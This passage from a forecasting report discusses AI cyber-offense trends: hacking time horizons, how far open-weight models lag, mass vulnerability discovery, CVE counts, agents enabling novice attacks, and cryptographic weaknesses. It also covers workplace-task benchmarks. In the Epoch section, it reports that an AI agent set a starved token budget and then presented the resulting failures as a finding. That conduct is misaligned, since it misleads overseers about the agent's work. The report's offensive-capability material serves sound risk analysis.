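| AISI, February 2026 | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |

Peters's figure covers the years since 2019, for which Lyptus found a doubling time almost twice as long, so the two agree less well than they seem to. The oldest models may explain the difference. If the horizon doubled every five months to reach six minutes in June 2025, GPT-2's horizon in November 2019 was about 0.03 seconds. The shortest task in the study takes half a second, so that end of the trend line is an extrapolation. The Decoder reports that in Lyptus's data, the horizon at GPT-2's release was 30 seconds.

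The recent trends from AISI and Lyptus are a better comparison, since they cover similar periods and both rely on experts' times. Their doubling times still differ by a month, at 4.7 and 5.7 months. From the same starting point, the faster trend gives a horizon about 1.4 times as long after a year. That difference is small compared with the three- to sevenfold effect of a larger token budget.

### How far behind open-weight models are

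Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it or prevent people from removing its safeguards. The time these models take to catch up with the best closed ones therefore gives a rough forecast of when today's hacking ability will be available to everyone.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag of leading open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The range comes from two ways of testing GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. On self-contained tasks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

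Other tests give similar results. Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. The lag can be longer for other open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier on AISI's self-contained tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it came out.

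AISI considers the evidence from the ranges weaker because it has only a few ranges. A model may also get stuck because it is bad at planning a long attack, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The setup probably underestimates open models slightly, since AISI made no special effort to get their best performance.

The same lag in months can mean different gaps in ability, depending on how fast the best closed models improve. If their horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months behind has a horizon about a third to just over half as long. If the true doubling time is nearer three months, its horizon is between a fifth and two-fifths as long. Open models can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows.

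UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how large the gap was in July. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, only three months after AISI announced the first completion by any model.

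AISI warned in its July study that the lag didn't show whether open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By autumn, one open model had matched it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, whose weights became public in November, did about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's model from June. The lag was therefore about five months, which is within the range given in the July study, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

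Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. GPT-6 Astra, which AISI was already testing in September, solved Zero Energy every time. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one should be able to do the same by about April 2027.

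## Finding unknown flaws in real software and cryptography

In most of AISI's tests, the designers planted the weaknesses, so they know that a solution exists and can tell when a model has found it. With real software, testers can't be sure of either. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it don't yet know about. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of vulnerabilities.

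### Why discoveries are harder to forecast than scores

Unlike a test score, which can't exceed 100%, the number of flaws found in a large program has no known upper limit. One way to estimate the total is to compare two independent searches. If the first finds 100 flaws and the second finds 80, with 20 on both lists, the first search found a quarter of the second's flaws, which suggests about 400 flaws in total. This estimate is usually too low, because the easiest flaws turn up in both searches. It also leaves out flaws that neither search was able to find but a stronger model may.

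A discovery may also require several skills in a row. Suppose it takes five steps and a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes all five 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the time. If its success rate on each step rises to 90%, it completes all five 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. Tests of the individual steps would show success rising by half, while the rate of discoveries rose more than sevenfold.

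Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows a jump of this kind. The company tests models' hacking ability, partly with a private set of hard tasks that combine several skills. The best models scored near zero on these tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn, while scores on easier tasks rose steadily. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps would produce that pattern, but Irregular also credits better training data and scaffolds, and the models and test set-ups changed over the period.

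Cheap repeated attempts raise the chance of a discovery. A model with an 8% chance per attempt has about a 57% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that lacks one of the necessary skills will keep failing at the same step. Someone also has to check which discoveries are real. A forecast of discoveries therefore needs assumptions about the budget for attempts and the number of people available to check the results.

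Finally, researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the software's developers have fixed it or a deadline, typically 90 days, has passed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, calls published flaws a "lagging indicator" of what models can do. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company will cut its deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027, because when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The number of published flaws could therefore rise early in 2027 even if models don't improve.

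### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software, and did not release the model to the public.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Outsiders can't check most of this total because the partners have published few details. The clearest confirmation comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

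Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how many of the model's findings had passed each stage of checking by 22 May. Six independent security firms did nearly all the reviewing, and Anthropic did the rest.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a possible vulnerability | 23,019 |
| Mythos Preview rated it high or critical | 6,202 |
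| Reviewers assessed it | 1,752 |
| Reviewers judged it real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers also rated it high or critical | 1,094 |

About 62% of the assessed findings were real and serious. Anthropic applied that share to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate holds only if the assessed findings are typical of the rest. Even without the estimate, the 1,094 confirmed cases are strong evidence that the model could find many serious flaws.

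Later evidence is more mixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by Anthropic's models up to 2 November, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the comparison. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found that developers had released fixes for 629 of the findings, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic's report. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws and reports that developers had fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Cornelißen attributes the higher rate to checking each finding before reporting it.

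Anthropic's dashboard gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but only for the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives figures for 26 August and 2 November. Between those dates, reviewed findings grew by 1,368 but valid ones grew by 1,433, so Anthropic must have reclassified some earlier findings or changed how it counts them.

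Software maintainers have also disagreed with the model's severity ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and found only one low-severity flaw. One project's experience doesn't outweigh more than a thousand reviewed cases, but it shows why forecasters should ask who confirmed the findings.

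The choice of measure matters even more. A question posed in early 2026 about how many flaws Mythos Preview would find in open-source software by late May could reasonably have resolved at 23,019 (flaws the model reported), 1,587 (flaws that reviewers judged real) or 75 (serious flaws fixed after Anthropic reported them). The largest number is about 300 times the smallest.

### What forecasters had expected

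The AI 2027 scenario came with a forecast of hacking ability, Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, published a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Dean gave numbers for the leading US company's best internal model:

| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours |
| April 2027 | None | 24 hours |

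Dean's Cybench forecast for 2025 was about right. The best public score was 82%, while the median respondent to the AI Digest survey had expected 62%. The comparison is inexact because Dean allowed the model ten attempts and was forecasting the score of the best internal model, which might have been higher than any public one.

Dean's hacking horizon is the length of task at which AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a team of five top professionals. It grows fivefold in 2025 and sixfold in 2026, doubling every 5.2 months and then every 4.6 months. Those doubling times are close to the 4.7 months that AISI later measured for its own horizon.

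The level of the forecast is much harder to score, because nobody has timed five-person teams on enough tasks. Interpolating between Dean's figures gives a forecast of about 1.5 hours for April 2026. By May, AISI had found that Mythos Preview could solve every task in its suite that takes one expert eight hours or more. The longest takes 12 hours, so five experts who could divide it perfectly would need 2.4 hours, which puts the model ahead of the forecast. But Dean assumed that contest tasks are easier than real hacking, and treated a perfect score on 25-hour contest tasks as a horizon of only five hours. Dividing 2.4 hours by five in the same way gives about half an hour, which is well short of the forecast.

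Dean didn't forecast how many flaws AI would find in real software or when it would first find serious ones at scale. Dean did forecast that AI would reach superhuman hacking ability in 2027. In April 2026, Anthropic made the weaker claim that models could surpass "all but the most skilled humans". The discoveries therefore don't show whether Dean's forecast was early or late.

Irregular was more cautious in its undated post, which uses data up to late 2025. It thought models could not yet carry out fully autonomous intrusions because they struggled to plan long attacks and recover from mistakes. It said some of these obstacles "may be resolved quickly" while others might last. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company within months, but Irregular's forecast is too vague to score because it allows for both outcomes.

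### The annual count of published vulnerabilities

One security forecast does have a number, a deadline and a long series of outcomes to check it against. FIRST, an international association of incident responders, forecasts how many new entries will appear each year in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each listed vulnerability an identifier.

FIRST uses a statistical model of past counts. DRJ's *FIRST Releases 2026 Vulnerability Report, Projecting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (2026) describes a model that allows for a structural change in the series in 2017 and 2018 and leaves more room for error above the central estimate than below it. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reports that the 2026 forecast had a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, or roughly half to double the median.

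FIRST's previous forecasts had been too low. Its 2024 forecast missed by more than 6,000 CVEs, according to *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* (Quinn, 2026). For 2025, DRJ's *FIRST Releases Vulnerability Forecast for 2025* gives an expected total of 45,505. FIRST put its error at 7.48%, but other counts of the year's total imply different errors. The website CVE.ICU counted 48,150, which implies an error of 5.5%, and Computer Weekly (2026) gives 49,972, which implies 8.9%.

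The 2026 miss is far larger. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count reached 100,222 on 13 November, while CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. With seven weeks left in the year, VulnCheck's count was already 69% above FIRST's median. If FIRST's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as its interval suggests, that count is near the 90th percentile of its forecast.

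The year's total may still fall inside FIRST's interval, but it would exceed the upper limit if the recent pace continued. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months. The difference between that count and CVE.ICU's November figure works out to about 540 CVEs a day since the end of August, though the two sites may count slightly differently. At that pace, the year would end at about 123,000.

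In the spring, FIRST's median forecast of 59,427 CVEs for the year still looked accurate. Spread evenly over the year, it implied about 19,800 by the end of April, and Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293. (Gamblin reported an overshoot of 46%, but measured it from a baseline of 43,757, well below FIRST's published median.) Gamblin then fitted a new model to data up to April and projected 65,632 CVEs for the year, including about 22,000 from May to August. The difference between Zero Day Clock's August total and Gamblin's April total is about 37,600. Refitting the trend didn't help much because the sharpest acceleration had not happened yet.

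### What the count measures

A CVE records that somebody reported a flaw and an authorised organisation gave it an identifier. The number of CVEs can rise because people find more flaws, people report more of them, or more organisations can issue identifiers. From January to April 2026, changes in reporting explained much of the growth. GitHub, which hosts software projects, published 4,313 CVEs, up from 785 in the same months of 2025. Gamblin explains that GitHub had expanded its staff and was adding identifiers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. VulnCheck's CVEs rose from 26 to 837 as it assigned identifiers to flaws no other organisation had claimed.

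Changes in reporting are a weaker explanation for the autumn. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing". Gamblin had predicted in May that such searches would become "structurally significant" in the second half of the year. That prediction was too vague to score precisely, but it was right in direction and a better guide than Gamblin's statistical model.

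The count also misses much of what AI finds. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 CVEs up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. This is consistent with the thousands of findings that reviewers confirmed, because partners can fix their own software without publishing anything, and many open-source findings are still waiting for a check or a fix. Mozilla published only 176 CVEs from January to April but fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 alone, so many of those fixes probably had no CVE of their own.

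The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a better measure of harm. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the year's total would be about 210, two thirds more than in 2025. Gamblin had argued that the extra CVEs barely increased defenders' work, since under 1% of those from GitHub and VulnCheck were likely to need urgent action. Google's figures suggest that the danger has grown too, even if most of the new CVEs don't contribute to it. The researchers think attackers are mainly getting faster at exploiting flaws that developers have already disclosed and fixed, which puts anyone slow to install updates at greater risk.

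### Novices, chatbots and agents

Harm also depends on how many people can use these abilities. AISI commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps people with little hacking skill. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half could use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Participants attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks.

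Access to AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for more technical participants, but the effects were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The chatbots' safeguards may have reduced the benefit, since half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused.

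RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code is an agent that can run commands and work through many steps by itself. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process got stuck.

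In the second study, the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of testing novices again, and concluded that anyone able to install it could get similar results. One model also used progress that another had left on a target system, which may have made some later attacks easier. Even with those reservations, an agent that needs so little guidance removes most of the difficulty that had stopped the novices.

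The agent succeeded where the chatbots hadn't partly because it carried out all the steps itself, while a chatbot user had to understand and apply each answer. A forecaster extrapolating from the trial would have expected hacking ability to spread slowly. But by the time RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, its researchers had already obtained the opposite result with models available in April.

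### Forecasting harm with expert judgement

An attack's success in a test doesn't show how much damage it would do in practice. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate that damage directly. For each of nine types of attack, they multiply four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

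Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 20%, the total is multiplied by 1.2⁴, which slightly more than doubles it. Someone who forecast the change in only one of them would predict a rise of just 20%.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the factors for attacks made without AI, using past attacks and security reports. For one type of attack, they then asked nine experts how each factor would change if AI reached given scores on Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench. The experts answered, discussed their disagreements and answered again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Language models playing the part of experts estimated the changes for the other types of attack. The researchers combined the estimates by simulation,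 repeatedly drawing a random value for each factor from its plausible range.

In seven of the nine cases, the models' abilities at that time increased the expected damage. The increase was larger if AI could reliably complete every task in the benchmarks. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more when the benchmark tasks were harder. The language models' estimates of harm were usually lower than the experts' and less uncertain.

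If each of the four factors could be twice or half its true value, and the errors are independent, the total could be off by a factor of about four. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree.

Errors in the benchmark scores used for this method carry over into its forecasts. For example, a forecaster who used the AI Digest survey's median for Cybench would have started from a score 20 points too low. The method also stops being informative once the benchmarks are saturated, and its forecasts would be hard to check because victims often don't know whether an attacker used AI. Its main advantage is that it separates forecasting what models can do from forecasting what attackers will do with them.

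### Weaknesses in cryptography

Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw was an error in one program's code, and a software update fixed it. A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method is worse, because it affects every program that uses the method.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported in July 2026 that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2⁶⁴. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The discovery took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's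 designers withdrew the scheme the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid.

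Nothing in the main forecasts of 2025 and early 2026 suggests that forecasters anticipated this. Dean gave no date or probability for AI weakening a cryptographic method, and the AI Digest survey for 2025 had no question about it. FIRST forecasts the number of CVEs regardless of their importance, so a weakness in a widely used method might add only a few. Forecasters elsewhere may have asked a more relevant question. Irregular's private set of tasks included analysing unfamiliar cryptographic designs, so the rise in scores on that set during 2025 was an early sign of progress in this area, but Irregular didn't use it to make a forecast.

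Such a question would also have been hard to resolve. If it had required a published attack on a named algorithm, the joint statement wouldn't count, even though a government agency has confirmed the discovery. If it had accepted any announcement by a developer, the resolution would have depended on what companies chose to reveal.

### When developers change what others can measure

Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected laboratories to withhold strong hacking scores. Moonshot instead reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

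Moonshot's choice therefore reduced its new model's measured gain by about a sixth. Outsiders know this only because Moonshot published both scores. If it had published only the lower one, a forecaster would have underestimated what the company could build, and perhaps what its next model would do if Moonshot stopped filtering the data.

The filtering also affects the estimated lag between open and closed models. An unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have done better on AISI's tests, so what Moonshot could build may have lagged by less than the five months implied by AISI's comparison with Mythos 5. Because anyone can download the weights, others can also try to train the missing skills back in.

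## How many workplace tasks AI can do: the MIT worker evaluations

Hacking tests show how far AI has advanced in one field. Its effect on employment depends more on the share of an economy's tasks that a model can do acceptably, and on whether that share rises smoothly or in jumps. Workers who try AI on their own tasks every year will have some warning if the share rises smoothly, but if it jumps, one year's results will be a poor guide to the next.

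Researchers need a list of workplace tasks to estimate what share of them AI can do. They often use O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, which divides each occupation into the tasks its workers perform. A recent version lists 18,786 tasks.

### How the study worked

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech tested language models on about a third of that list. They published their first results in spring 2026 and a revision with far more data in July.

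The researchers first had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could cut the time a worker spends on each task by at least 10%. It selected 11,768 tasks, or 62.6%. This filter is generous because it includes mostly physical work if a small part involves text. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. The researchers gave these to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and asked for answers of at most 700 words.

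People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without knowing that AI had written them. Each person rated five models' answers to one example on a scale from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A score of 7 means "minimally sufficient", so the manager would accept the work without edits. An 8 means average quality for a human worker, and a 9 means superior quality. The July version contains 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks.

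In the second quarter of 2024, the best models produced minimally sufficient work on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, that share had risen to just over 70%.

Success varied by occupation. The table gives results for some of the 22 job families, averaged over all 41 models, old and new.

| Job family | Minimally sufficient | Average task length |
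|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

The study tested only the parts of a repairer's work that a model can do in text, so AI won't necessarily replace repairers before lawyers. The legal figure also comes from only 600 ratings by about 120 people.

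AI's chance of success depends more on the quality required than on the occupation. For a one-hour task, the curves in the first version of the paper give AI a 63% chance of producing minimally sufficient work, a 52% chance of average work or better, and a 28% chance of superior work.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues describe two ways in which automation could spread. In a "crashing wave", models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks within a short time. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually on tasks of every length. On a chart of success against task length, a wave is a steep curve that moves to the right, and a tide is a nearly flat curve that moves up. Here is an invented example of each:

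| | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, first year | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| Wave, second year | Almost 100% | 98% | 50% |
| Tide, first year | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Tide, second year | 67% | 60% | 52% |

The MIT results look like a rising tide, in that newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length, and most job families improved by similar amounts. Success also declines gradually as tasks get longer. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at one length succeeds about 53% of the time on tasks ten times as long. With the steeper slope that Mertens and colleagues calculate from METR's data, its success rate would fall to 34%.

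The researchers suggest that the slopes differ because METR uses software and research tasks with definite answers, while most office work has no single right answer. Their own results make the subject matter an unlikely explanation. The slope for computer and mathematical occupations is −0.29, almost the same as the −0.27 for all occupations and far from METR's −1.08. (These are changes in log-odds for each tenfold increase in task length.)

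The testing method is a more likely cause. METR mostly uses a program to check whether the model's work is correct. A worker who reads 700 words about a 20-hour engineering task can judge whether the answer looks competent, but can't easily tell whether it would work. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could instead have made the curve steeper by hurting models on long tasks, though 84% of answers were under 600 words.

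Errors in the data could also flatten the curve. To explain the whole difference from METR, workers' estimates of task length would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5, which the researchers consider implausible. They also doubt that errors in the ratings matter much. If a fifth of the ratings were coin flips, a true success rate of 95% would appear as 86%, and a true rate of 20% as 26%. That would reduce the slope by roughly a fifth to a third, but the MIT slope is three quarters smaller than METR's.

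Progress on individual tasks can be sudden even when the average curve is flat. If AI mastered each task in a single month, but those months were spread over ten years and had little to do with how long the tasks take, the chart would show a gradual rise while each worker experienced a sudden change. METR's results for GPT-5 hint at this, since the model always succeeded at some tasks near its time horizon and always failed at others. The MIT finding is therefore good evidence that the average won't jump, but weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that individual workers are unlikely to be caught by surprise.

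### Slow gains and a fast doubling time

The study's main equation for the best models is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.438 − 0.308 log₁₀ T + 0.411 R

Here p is the chance of minimally sufficient work, T is the time a person needs in minutes, and R is the model's release date in years since January 2023. The left side is the log-odds of success. It falls by 0.308 when a task is ten times longer and rises by 0.411 when the model is released a year later.

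If models succeed at a task 60% of the time, a year of progress raises their success rate modestly, to 69% (an increase in log-odds from 0.405 to 0.816).

The time horizon grows much faster, about 22-fold over a year. Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.308 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.093, and models gain that much in 0.093/0.411 years, or 2.7 months. As with METR's horizon, small gains in success produce large gains in task length because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and here it falls much more slowly than in METR's data.

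The doubling time is therefore a poor way to compare the two studies. If the MIT curve were as steep as METR's, the same yearly gain of 0.411 in log-odds would double the horizon only every 9.5 months. METR's doubling time of 165 days on its old task suite, combined with its steeper slope, implies a yearly gain of about 0.72. Success rates thus rose considerably faster on METR's tasks, although the doubling time was twice as long.

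Even at 0.72 a year, average success at a given task length would take about six years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is far from a crashing wave. At the MIT pace, it would take almost 11 years.

The estimated doubling time fell from 3.8 months in the first version to 2.7 in the July revision, while the estimated yearly gain in success rate stayed around 9 percentage points, within the first version's range of 8 to 11. Because the doubling time can be this unstable, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

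### The forecast for 2030

If the trend continues, the researchers expect AI to do minimally sufficient work on most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. This range mostly reflects differences between tasks, with long ones near the bottom and short ones near the top, and isn't an 80% or 90% interval of the kind forecasters usually give. At the start of 2030, the equation gives about 96% for a six-minute task, 93% for a task of median length (2.75 hours) and 89% for a 120-hour task.

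The headline rise from 60% to 70% in 15 months is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds a year. Extending that gain in a straight line on the log-odds scale gives a success rate of about 91% at the end of 2029. The full equation gives 94% for the same 90-minute tasks, because the fitted success rate in 2025 was slightly above 71% and small differences add up over four years. Extending the percentages themselves in a straight line would give 100% by spring 2029 and impossible values above 100% after that.

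It is harder to know whether log-odds will keep rising in a straight line. The forecast extends 15 months of data by more than four years. Most of the data lie between 44% and 67%, where an S-shaped curve is almost straight, so they contain little information about how progress slows near the top. The researchers got similar forecasts with another S-shaped curve, but that curve also approaches 100%.

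The real ceiling on success rates may be lower. Participants rated only AI answers, so nobody knows what share of competent human work they would have accepted. If a fifth of the ratings were coin flips, even a perfect model would score only 90%. Measured success could then level off below the forecast even if the models kept improving.

The forecast could also be too low. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound because growth in computing power and progress in algorithms may slow down. But by late 2026 the evidence suggested that progress was speeding up, at least for well-specified tasks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. If the yearly gain in log-odds had doubled at the start of 2026, 90-minute tasks would reach 90% in spring 2027 instead of autumn 2028.

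Researchers can test this forecast before 2030. The equation implies that the best models at the end of 2026 will have a success rate of about 80% on tasks of median length. Researchers could run those models on the same examples and have workers rate the answers in the same way. The published results only cover models up to August 2025, so the forecast is still untested.

### What the forecast leaves out

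The forecast covers only tasks that passed the first filter, so a 91% success rate on them would mean success at 57% of all tasks in O*NET. That figure still overstates the share AI could take over, because many of the tasks are only partly text and the study tested only the part a model could complete in writing. It is also a share of tasks, not of working hours or wages.

Minimally sufficient work isn't good enough for many purposes. The researchers also forecast that by 2030 success rates will be 85% to 96% for average quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality. The forecast for superior quality is much bolder, since the models in the study reached that standard only about a quarter of the time.

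The study's prompts supplied information that workers in a real job have to find themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), describes a test on Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged their work by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

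This 65% is a share of requirements within tasks, so it isn't comparable with the MIT success rates. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An outsider might well have rated its report minimally sufficient.

Hong and colleagues also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch AI had begun to automate it. If they keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average score will understate progress. A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard for employees.

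Finally, a job combines many tasks, and the chances of success on each multiply, as they do for the steps in finding a software flaw. If AI does each of ten independent tasks acceptably 70% of the time, the chance that it does all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the success rate on each task rises to 91%, that chance rises to 39%. Real tasks aren't independent, and a person can correct some failures, but a smooth rise in success on single tasks could still produce a much sharper rise in the number of jobs AI can do from start to finish.

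Most jobs also include tasks the study didn't cover. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, notes that using a computer is only part of most people's work, and that even at a computer, AI is much worse than people at parts of many tasks. Mertens told MIT Sloan that he expects companies to divide work differently between people and AI, and doesn't expect whole occupations to disappear.

### GDPval: comparing AI with professionals

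OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI output directly with human work, which the MIT study does not do. Its 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

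In GDPval, the model produces a real piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. An expert in the field then compares it with a professional's version, without knowing which is which, and judges whether the model's version is better, equally good or worse. Epoch AI notes that the occupations are the highest-paid mainly digital ones in each sector, so GDPval covers a much narrower part of the economy than O*NET does.

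The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The figures come from OpenAI. BusinessGhana (*OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range of jobs*), Gizmodo and Aigazine reported the earlier ones, and the latest ones here come from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5.

| Model | Score published | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
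| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Patwardhan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that past scores had improved "roughly linearly over time", and a forecaster at the time could reasonably have extended the line. The best score rose by about 2.3 points a month between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Eight more months at that rate gives 66% for April 2026, 19 points below the actual score. A straight line in log-odds gives 70%. Neither line deserves much confidence because each is fitted to only two points, but both projections were too low, like most of the benchmark forecasts since 2021.

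Performance also rose much faster on GDPval than in the MIT study. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, the log-odds of a win or tie on GDPval rose by 1.74. Over almost the same 15 months, the log-odds of minimally sufficient work in the MIT study rose by about 0.51. The progress on GDPval is hard to describe as slow, since models went from losing 86% of comparisons to losing 15% in less than two years.

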